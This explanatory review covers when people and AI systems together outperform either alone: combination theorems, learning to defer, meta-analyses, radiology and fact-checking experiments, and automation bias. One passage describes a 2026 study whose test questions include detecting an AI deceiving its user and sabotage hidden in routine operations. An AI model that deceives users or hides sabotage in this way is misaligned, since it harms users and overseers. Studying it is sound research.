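A person and an AI can do better together than either would alone even if the person rejects most of the AI's correct advice. In the colitis study, when clinicians were wrong and the AI was right, they rejected its answer 345 times and accepted it 174 times. They made up for this by overriding 494 of its errors.

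### Why following the more confident party can fail

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that a person and an AI who settle disagreements by following whoever is more confident can be less accurate together than either is alone, even if both are perfectly calibrated. Their theorem covers any fixed rule that combines the two parties' probabilities for a case into a yes or a no, such as by averaging them. The only such rules guaranteed to do at least as well as the *less* accurate party are those that essentially always follow the same party. Because these rules use a separate probability for every case, the theorem is stronger than Campagner and colleagues suggest when they describe it as a result about rules that use only overall accuracy.

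This example uses the construction in their proof. A claims handler and an AI each estimate the probability of fraud for 100 claims that an insurer has flagged as suspicious.

| Claims | Truth | Handler's estimate | AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Honest | 75% | 33% |
| 30 | Fraudulent | 75% | 100% |
| 5 | Fraudulent | 100% | 33% |
| 10 | Honest | 33% | 75% |
| 30 | Fraudulent | 100% | 75% |
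| 5 | Fraudulent | 33% | 100% |
| 10 | Honest | 0% | 0% |

The handler and the AI are both calibrated. Of the 40 claims to which the handler gives a 75% chance of fraud, 30 are fraudulent. Each alone classifies 85 claims correctly. Following whichever is more confident classifies only 80 correctly, because it misclassifies all 20 claims where one estimate is 75% and the other is 33%. Averaging the estimates misclassifies the same 20. The handler's 75% is accurate across all the claims to which she gives that figure, but the ones the AI puts at 33% are all honest.

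The theorem has an exception for certainty. If the insurer follows the handler except where the AI's estimate is 0% or 100%, it gets 90 claims right. Peng and colleagues suggest dividing work this way, with one party deciding and the other overriding only obvious mistakes.

An insurer can do better still by learning what each combination of the two estimates indicates. If its records show that every claim given 75% by one and 33% by the other was honest, it can classify all 100 correctly. It would also help if the person and the AI made independent errors, but nobody can guarantee that when both read the same file.

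The theorem shows that simple rules can fail, not that they usually do. It also assumes that performance is measured by counting right and wrong answers. If the insurer instead scores probabilities by their squared error, averaging the person's and the AI's probabilities never does worse than the less accurate of the two.

### Why a fixed weight isn't enough

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into types and ask how much weight the person should have on each. Let h be the person's average loss on a type of case, a the AI's, and w the weight on the person. They model the joint loss as

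(1 − w)a + wh.

If w is the same for every type, the overall joint loss is (1 − w)A + wH, where A and H are the AI's and the person's average losses across all cases. This loss lies between A and H, so a fixed weight cannot produce synergy. Varying the weight by type cannot produce it either if one party is at least as good as the other on every type.

In their example, doctors and an AI grade the severity of a disease, and the loss is the number of grades by which a rating is wrong. The patients are split evenly between two types.

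| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's loss | 1.15 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| AI's loss | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the doctor | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Joint loss | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The joint loss is lower than either party's because the doctor has more weight where she is better. With the same average losses but smaller differences between the types (1 and 0.5 for the doctor, 0.35 and 0.65 for the AI), the same weights give a joint loss of 0.53, slightly worse than the AI alone. If the doctor's weight is instead 0.9 on the type where she is worse and 0.1 on the other, the joint loss rises to 0.79, worse than either alone.

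When the AI is better on average, the general condition for synergy is

(H − A) × (average of w) < Cov(w, a − h).

The covariance on the right is large when the person gets more weight on the cases where the AI does worse relative to her. It must exceed the left side, which is the loss from giving any weight to the party who is worse on average. In the table, the left side is 0.125 and the right side is 0.175, so the gain over the AI is 0.05.

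Type 2 patients are worse off, since their loss rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46. Donahue and colleagues prove that whenever there is synergy in this model, at least one type of case does no better than with the person alone. This is a serious problem if the types correspond to, say, ethnic groups.

These limits assume that the joint loss on each type lies between the two parties' losses. Averaging numerical estimates can break this assumption. If the handler would pay €9,000, the AI's figure is €7,200 and the right amount is €8,100, a fixed weight of one half on each gives exactly the right amount, so the joint loss is lower than either party's.

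### How different do the errors need to be?

People and image classifiers do tend to make different mistakes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had people and several neural networks label noisy photographs. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person's and a network's underlying confidence in the labels, against about 0.7 for two people or two networks. In their model, combining two equally good parties with correlation ρ multiplies their ability to tell right labels from wrong ones by

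√(2 / (1 + ρ)),

which is 1.20 at a correlation of 0.4 and 1.08 at 0.7.

The benefit in that model shrinks as the correlation rises, but disappears only when it reaches 1. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) proposes a lower cutoff, above which no rule based on confidence can produce synergy. The formula for this cutoff is an approximation for parties that do little better than chance, and the paper only sketches the proof, so the cutoff is a weak basis for ruling out a particular pairing.

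In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) made people and LLMs more accurate together than either was alone by learning how to combine their answers. Neuroscientists and three Llama 2 models chose which of two versions of a research abstract had the real results. A logistic regression then learned from past answers how much weight to give each participant's confidence. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but adding a person improved every team of one, two or three models. When the researchers combined the answers without the confidence ratings, adding a person no longer reliably helped.

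Newer models have long overtaken Llama 2, and Yáñez and colleagues deliberately avoided the strongest models of the time because a vastly superior partner might leave a person nothing to add. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a similar limit from a model in which a very strong AI does better alone than with a person, because people misuse its advice. If the AI and the person have largely the same information, a weak AI also fails to help, so synergy is possible only within a range of AI capability that narrows as their information overlaps more.

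### Learning when to defer to a person

A good rule may need to reflect how the person and the AI behave together, and an AI can learn such a rule from examples. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) calls this *learning to defer*, where deferring means delegating a case to a person. An older method, rejection learning, gives every deferral the same penalty, so the AI defers whenever its confidence is low enough. The photograph experiment used this kind of rule.

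Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed cost with the person's own loss on the case. Training minimises the sum over all cases of

(1 − s) × (AI's loss) + s × (person's loss),

where s is 1 if the AI defers and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an AI is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would send them to a doctor, but if she is even worse at recognising them, the AI should decide despite its low confidence.

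Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that the best rule is to defer when the person's chance of being right on *this case* is at least as high as the AI's. They also found a practical way to learn it. Their classifier has one output for each possible label and an extra output for "defer". Training raises the output for the correct label, and also raises "defer" whenever the person answered that example correctly. If the person's chance of being right is m and the probability of a label is η, ideal training produces the outputs

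η / (1 + m) for the label and m / (1 + m) for "defer".

The classifier then chooses the option with the highest output. If its best label has a probability of 0.6 and the person has a 0.8 chance of being right, the outputs are 0.33 for the label and 0.44 for deferring, so it defers to the person.

They tested this on small photographs in ten categories, simulating a person by drawing from real annotators' answers. The simulated person got 95.2% right, and the joint system got 96.3%. A simpler method, which trained the classifier separately and then compared its confidence with the person's predicted accuracy, got 95.1%.

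Training both parts together helps because a classifier with limited data or capacity can focus on the cases the person handles poorly. In a test with only 2,000 training images and a simulated person who knew five of the ten categories perfectly, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the simpler method.

A deferral system can be less fair than either the classifier or the person alone. Mozannar and Sontag also measured how much more often tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged as hateful or offensive than other tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the classifier and 3 for a simulated person, but 45 when the simpler method combined them.

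Both research teams tested their methods on simulated people. Real people may answer differently once they know that the AI has deferred, as they did with the wildlife pictures, and a system trained on one handler's mistakes may work badly with her successor. Later researchers extended the method to choose among several experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that many of the training methods in use are not guaranteed to find a perfect division of cases, even if the model could represent one.

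### Is synergy the right goal?

A hospital could achieve synergy by buying a less accurate AI. The endoscopists achieved synergy with an AI that was right 73% of the time. If the hospital switched to one that was right 95% of the time, synergy would probably disappear, but patients would be better off if the doctors mostly followed the new AI. Ferrario and colleagues note that nobody can achieve synergy with a perfect AI.

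They also object that synergy is relative, can be known only afterwards and does not account for cost. They say it lacks a good theory of how people and AI systems combine their judgements, and that an average gain can hide worse results for some groups. They advise regulators not to require synergy, because companies would then pursue a relative score instead of a reliable process.

They respond to these objections by keeping synergy as a form of evidence. They draw on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results. A patient can't check a diagnosis that her doctor reached with an AI, but she can have good reason to accept it if that way of working has proved reliable. Past synergy is evidence of reliability because it shows that the doctor and the AI correct each other's mistakes. This evidence is neither necessary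 nor sufficient, and it should carry less weight after the AI changes. Validation, staff training and monitoring also count as evidence.

One of their examples is a forensic laboratory that uses a speaker-recognition tool to compare recordings of robbery calls with interviews of suspects. The examiner and the tool are both accurate and usually agree, so combining their judgements improves results only slightly, while each extra check takes the examiner's time and delays court cases. The laboratory can be highly reliable without aiming for synergy.

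To account for such costs, Ferrario and colleagues define a net gain,

net gain = Δ − λc,

where Δ is how far the joint loss falls below that of the better party, c is the cost of working together, and λ is the improvement that the organisation demands per unit of cost. The endoscopists' Δ was 3.4 percentage points. If a hospital demands at least one point for each extra minute per case, working with the AI is worthwhile only if it adds less than 3.4 minutes.

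The reply is more convincing for managers than for patients. A patient who knows that joint diagnoses are right 80% of the time learns little more from hearing that the AI alone is right 73% of the time. The hospital's managers need both figures to decide whether to keep paying for the doctor and the AI together.

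## How often do joint decisions beat the better of the two in experiments?

On average, a person and an AI system together do worse than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone (augmentation), but did not outperform the better of the two (synergy).

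The review covers the 74 papers, out of 5,126, that reported how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, which gave 370 results in all.

### Effect sizes and what they show

Some of these studies measured accuracy and others measured errors or quality. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to an effect size called Hedges' g:

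g = J × (joint average − baseline average) / s.

Here, s is the standard deviation of the scores, and J is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1. The baseline is the better party's score when measuring synergy and the person's score when measuring augmentation. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, g = −0.23 means the joint score was about 2.3 points below the baseline.

| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
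|---|---|---|
| Joint against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Joint against the better party | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| … when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| … when the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

Dropping any single experiment leaves the average for synergy between −0.28 and −0.19. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign that journals had favoured studies with synergy. They did find signs of such a bias for augmentation, so its average of 0.64 may be too high.

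The results varied widely. About 98% of the variation in the synergy figures reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average does not reliably predict how any particular human–AI pair will perform.

In decision tasks, which supplied about 85% of the results, people chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant (p = 0.006). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work involves much routine filling-in that a person can leave to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer.

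An insurer could avoid that duplication by having software estimate the repair cost while a claims handler decides whether the policy covers the damage. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate subtasks in advance like this. Their average effect was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to tell whether dividing the work this way helps.

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. Confidence may still be useful, because the analysis recorded only whether people saw it. In the experiment with coloured dots, how much confidence helped depended on how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

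### Birds and hotel reviews

One research team gave people two tasks: finding fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | Person | AI | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone explains the difference by saying that a person who is better at a task is probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This is a hypothesis, because the pooled data don't measure that ability directly.

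Part of the explanation may simply be that the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the AI systems in the analysis. Someone who ignored the AI on every bird would still match the better of the two, so each error it helped her correct would put the pair ahead. But if she ignored it on every hotel review, she would be 18 percentage points behind the AI. People also had less to add on the hotel reviews. If the two parties' errors were unrelated, then out of every 100 reviews, only the person would be right on about 15 and only the AI on about 33. For birds, the figures would be 22 and 14.

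### Did people have a chance to learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that the average is so low because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. They re-examined all 74 papers and found that a typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and never told participants the right answers. Only ten studies included conditions with feedback after each case.

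| Condition | Results | g for synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The estimate for feedback combined with explanations is positive, but it is based on 24 results and its interval includes zero, so it doesn't establish that the combination produces synergy. There is stronger evidence that, among studies with explanations, those with feedback did better than those without, by 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). An explanation may make a wrong answer more persuasive, and feedback lets people find out how often that happens.

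None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways. The pattern held when Berger and colleagues controlled for the other features Vaccaro's team had recorded, one at a time, but such checks are limited with only ten studies. Experiments that directly examine learning have had mixed results. Feedback didn't help the online workers who delegated photographs, but the trivia players learned a good deal about their AI teammates.

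*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. This drop doesn't show whether they had learned that the AI was usually right or had stopped checking it so carefully. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change.

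### A test on 1,886 questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues looked for synergy across a much wider range of tasks. They collected 1,886 questions on expert knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception, and put them to more than 420 online participants and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

The researchers asked the model each question 20 times, took its most common answer, and adjusted its stated confidence to match its accuracy. For the human answer, they used the majority answer of up to three participants. They excluded 300 factual questions because the AI got 98.3% of the scored ones right, which left almost nothing to improve. They tuned the routing rules on 40% of the remaining questions and tested them on the other 952.

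| Who decided | Questions correct |
|---|---|
| People (majority answer) | 49.9% |
| AI alone | 68.9% |
| Best routing rule | 69.3% |

One of the two best rules used the people's answer only when their confidence was above one threshold and the AI's was below another. Its gain of 0.4 points is about four questions out of 952. The researchers estimate that their test had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the gain may not be real.

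People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so no routing rule could have raised the AI's score by more than 8.9 percentage points. Given the overall scores, the AI must have been right where people were wrong on about 28% of questions, three times as many. A rule that always sided with people when they disagreed with the AI would therefore have lost far more correct answers than it gained. The AI's confidence was little help in choosing between them, because it was similar for right and wrong answers. On the deception questions, it was no better than chance. The rules therefore kept the AI's answer on 93% to 99% of questions.

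In the deception tasks, people and the AI made different kinds of errors. People noticed social manipulation and patterns familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI detected technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. A routing rule based on both confidence and the type of threat might do better than one based on confidence alone.

Xu and colleagues also tried to make people more useful on the 191 questions where the AI was least sure. They showed participants the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 of these questions used for testing, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%.

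About two thirds of the overall improvement came from questions on which the AI needed no help. People improved by 17.4 points on questions that the AI had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it had got wrong. They also tended to settle on the first answer shown, even when the second was right. Routing questions between people and AI did beat either alone on these difficult questions when the researchers analysed each participant's answers separately, but the gain was not significant when they used majority answers.

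In another condition, the AI split each question into about nine parts, people worked on the parts where its confidence was below 80%, and the AI assembled a final answer. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and 10 points on factual searches, fell by 42 points on graduate-level science, and didn't change on questions about deception. Dividing a task in advance helps only if the subtasks include the question that matters. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening, and none addressed whether the AI in the conversation was deceiving its user.

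The participants were not experts, which is a serious limitation for the science questions, and stronger models have overtaken GPT-5-mini.

### Radiologists with and without AI

Experts don't necessarily gain from AI advice either. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers took the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct diagnosis.

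The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC for telling patients with a condition from those without it was 0.85. A statistical model that combined the AI's predictions with the radiologists' raised this to 0.88, so the radiologists' predictions contained useful information that the AI's did not.

Seeing the AI's predictions brought the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the specialists' diagnosis. The predictions made their estimates more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%.

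To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist changes her mind:

new log-odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (her original log-odds).

Someone who combined the evidence correctly would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence and their own. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, an estimated 0.26, compared with 0.88 for their own. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

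Suppose 15% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts one patient's chance at 45%, while the AI puts it at 30%. If she treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, she will raise her own, because 30% is above the 15% average. But the AI's estimate already takes the same shadow into account and is lower than hers, which is probably a reason to lower her own. When the AI's predictions were between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas a correct calculation would have lowered them.

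The researchers then worked out who should decide each case, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis is costly enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. If radiologists could learn to combine the evidence correctly, it would be worth showing them the prediction much more often.

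### Choosing between automation and assistance

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a way to find the best division without testing every possible arrangement. It needs one curve, V(x), which gives people's accuracy when they see that the AI puts the probability of a statement being true at x. A calibrated AI deciding alone is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The organisation should therefore automate a case when

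max(x, 1 − x) > V(x),

and otherwise give it to a person.

The estimate of the curve comes from an experiment in which 1,501 online participants each checked 30 statements with the help of probabilities from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. When the AI put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by following the AI. A second experiment with new participants compared several arrangements.

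| Arrangement | Statements correct |
|---|---|
| People decide without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People decide with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI produced synergy, a gain of 1.6 points over the AI alone. Showing people the AI's probability for the statements they received added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. In this experiment, as in radiology, giving each case to the right party helped more than having both consider it.

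### What happens as AI gets stronger?

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates the 2024 meta-analysis for generative AI and finds the same pattern. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (augmentation of 0.53, from 1,955 results) but worse than the better of the two alone (synergy of −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18, from the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone). The old and new synergy intervals overlap, so joint performance hasn't clearly worsened relative to the better of the two. Most studies still don't test the AI alone, so we can't tell from them whether the person improved on the AI's result or only did better than they would have unaided.

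*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tested rules for routing decisions between people and AI, using Gemini and Sonnet models on 3,163 items. On one set of 717 items, Sonnet got 53.4% right and unaided people got 46.1%. None of the twelve combinations of model, form of help and routing rule beat the AI it used. Choosing the right answer whenever either Sonnet or the person had it would have reached 70.4%, so the two made some of their errors on different items, but the routing rules failed to take advantage of this.

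Agarwal and colleagues estimated how a stronger model would change the results in fact-checking. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on 5,000 of their statements and used the curve from the earlier participants to predict how well people would do with the new model.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything with the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
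| Best division between AI and people | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements given to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Before rounding, the gain from involving people falls from 2.3 points to 0.4. Giving people the final say on every statement now lowers performance by more than three points. Even 0.4 may be optimistic, because the calculation assumes that people do as well on the statements that are hard for the new model as on those that were hard for the old one. Some of those statements may have no clear answer. The researchers checked 20 of the new model's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the data.

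People working with AI can outperform the AI alone even when the AI is much better than they are. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly and GPT-4o alone answered 71%, yet people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself, so they weren't just choosing between two finished answers. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports that people who set stock orders with advice from an LLM scored about 10% higher than the better of the person and the LLM working separately, when all had the output of a standard ordering algorithm. But when *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) combined independent forecasts of how new ventures would perform, no pairing of a person with an LLM beat the best LLM. The forecasters had not worked with the AI, which may be why adding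 their forecasts didn't help.

If the organisation can only choose between the person's answer and the AI's, the possible gain over the AI alone shrinks as the AI improves. Suppose a claims handler is right on 80 claims in 100 and an AI on 95, and their errors are unrelated. She will be right on four claims that the AI gets wrong, and wrong on 19 that the AI gets right. To improve on the AI, she has to override it on more of the four than of the 19.

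Her involvement could still be worthwhile if she knows something the AI doesn't, as the radiologists did when they saw the clinical history, or if the four errors were far more serious than the others. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a hospital may reasonably accept lower average accuracy if its doctors catch rare mistakes that would do great harm.

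## Why do people rely on AI too much or too little, and what helps?

A doctor can correct an AI's rare mistakes only if she notices them and trusts herself enough to overrule it. *Over-reliance* means following the AI when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. Both rates can be calculated from counts that Campagner and colleagues collected from clinical studies. When radiologists reading knee scans were right and the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer 9% of the time. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they rejected its answer 84% of the time. For endoscopists assessing colorectal lesions, the figures were 36% and 23%. Although the endoscopists adopted the AI's mistakes far more often, they achieved synergy and the radiologists didn't, partly because the endoscopists also accepted most of its good advice.

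### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. People rely on the recommendation instead of searching for evidence themselves, so they miss what would have changed their minds.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest measurement of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

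| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones, so it somewhat overstates the harm. The error rate was also far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment shows that even very experienced radiologists are susceptible, but its results can't be used to predict how many cancers a hospital will miss.

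People can also rely too much on an AI when it flags nothing. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small and used cases chosen to include many AI errors, but the size of the drop suggests that readers took the absence of a mark as a sign that there was no cancer.

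Overreliance on AI may have little to do with the advice coming from a machine. In another experiment, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

### Anchoring and fluency

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. In the best-known demonstration, published by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the first number and stop adjusting too early. A claims handler who sees the AI's figure of €7,200 before she opens the file may therefore settle on €7,500 for damage that she would otherwise have put at €9,000.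 Unlike someone with pure automation bias, she has assessed the damage herself, but she started from the AI's figure.

People can also rely on AI too little because they anchor on their own first answer. Sánchez reports a trial by Goh and colleagues, who randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4, a leading model at the time. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that some physicians stuck to their initial diagnoses and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. They also suggest that physicians may have prompted GPT-4 poorly, but the trial tested neither explanation.

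LLMs add a further difficulty because they write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Hesitation is often a sign that a person is unsure, and a reader who expects the same sign from an LLM will miss its errors. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025), people were more confident in an LLM's answers when the explanations were longer, even though those answers were no more accurate. Sánchez found no clinical study that directly tested whether fluent language increases automation bias.

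### Aversion and appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants could base forecasts on a statistical model or on human judgement. Those who had seen the model perform were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human forecaster. This may be because people expect a machine to be either reliable or broken, but expect a person to learn from mistakes.

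Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. People in their experiments made an estimate, received advice and could then revise it. The usual measure of how much someone relies on advice in such experiments is

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A handler who starts at €9,000, receives advice of €7,200 and ends at €8,100 has moved halfway towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. Participants relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from people.

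This preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and their estimates were less accurate as a result.

The two findings are compatible, because Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail. Logg and colleagues point out that other researchers often cite the 2015 paper as evidence about how much people use algorithms in general, although it is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err. What people know about the alternatives matters too. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) found that patients preferred a human to an AI medical provider only when the two had performed equally well in the past, and clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had done better. The experiments they reanalysed had seemed to show that patients always prefer a human.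 *In Praise of Computation* reports that people choosing between a human and an algorithm in a variety of settings were about equally divided. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, though many others did not.

An insurer that circulates every mistake its software makes, and none of the mistakes its handlers make, should therefore expect under-reliance.

### When following the AI is rational

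Much of what looks like over-reliance may be reasonable. In a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 studies, Grove and colleagues found that algorithms were on average about 10% more accurate than human judgement. Someone who can't tell whether her own answer or the algorithm's is right should go with whichever is right more often, even though this will sometimes lead her into an error she would have avoided alone.

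In the earlier example, the handler is right on 80 claims in 100 and the AI is right on 95, with four claims where only she is right. If she always follows the AI, her rate of over-reliance is 100%, but she gets 95 claims right. Ignoring the AI would reduce that rate to zero, but she would then get only 80 right.

The radiologists in the mammogram experiment also had some excuse for trusting the system. Someone who has no prior opinion of a system and sees it give ten right answers out of ten can reasonably estimate its accuracy at (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%, which is higher than the radiologists' own accuracy. Their trust was a mistake on the 12 mammograms where the image contradicted the system's suggestion. The most experienced radiologists, who could read the images best, were the most likely to reject those suggestions.

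Relying on AI has worked well in real breast cancer screening. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. With AI, the radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with 44% less reading. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 without it), so the radiologists saved time without missing more cancers.

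This defence of reliance assumes that somebody knows how accurate the AI is, but often none of its users do. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can't work out these rates, so the hospital has to measure them, and separately for the kinds of patient on which the system might do worse.

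### Specifying, handing over and checking

When AI advises a person on a single case, someone else has already defined the question. A person who gives work to an LLM has to define the question herself, decide which parts to hand over, and judge a result she didn't produce. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, call these demands *metacognitive* because they require people to think about their own goals, knowledge and confidence. The demands grow when an AI agent works through many steps by itself, because the user has fewer chances to step in and more depends on her initial instructions and final checks.

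Many people specify very little when they give an AI a task. In an experiment by Kewenig and colleagues, 297 workers wrote professional briefs with an LLM and could win £20 for each brief ranked among the best five. On their second brief, 119 of them pasted in at least half of the scenario or of the short task reminder that the researchers had given them. This can be reasonable, since a good description may be all the model needs, but it leaves out whatever the writer knows that the description doesn't mention. Such omissions can be serious with an agent. If a manager tells an agent to close every claim that has been inactive for a year and forgets to exclude those in dispute, she may not discover the mistake until it has sent 300 letters.

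For deciding what to hand over, Tsim and Gutoreva (2026), in *SCAN*, propose that people first ask what they know about the task. They sort tasks into four groups:

- *Complement*: she could do the task herself, so she can let the AI do it and verify the result.
- *Aid*: she knows part of what the task requires, and the AI supplies the rest.
- *Substitute*: she couldn't do it even with an expert's help, but the AI can produce a generic answer.
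- *Non-negotiable*: the task needs another person's experience or accountability, as with mentoring, personnel decisions and ethical reviews.

Tsim and Gutoreva have not tested whether people who sort tasks this way do better. Their proposal is useful because it ties delegation to the ability to check the result, and so marks Substitute as the dangerous group. But it asks people to judge their own knowledge, and the online workers delegated photographs badly because they lacked metaknowledge. The case for the Non-negotiable group also depends on assertions about what AI can't provide, which may not hold as systems improve.

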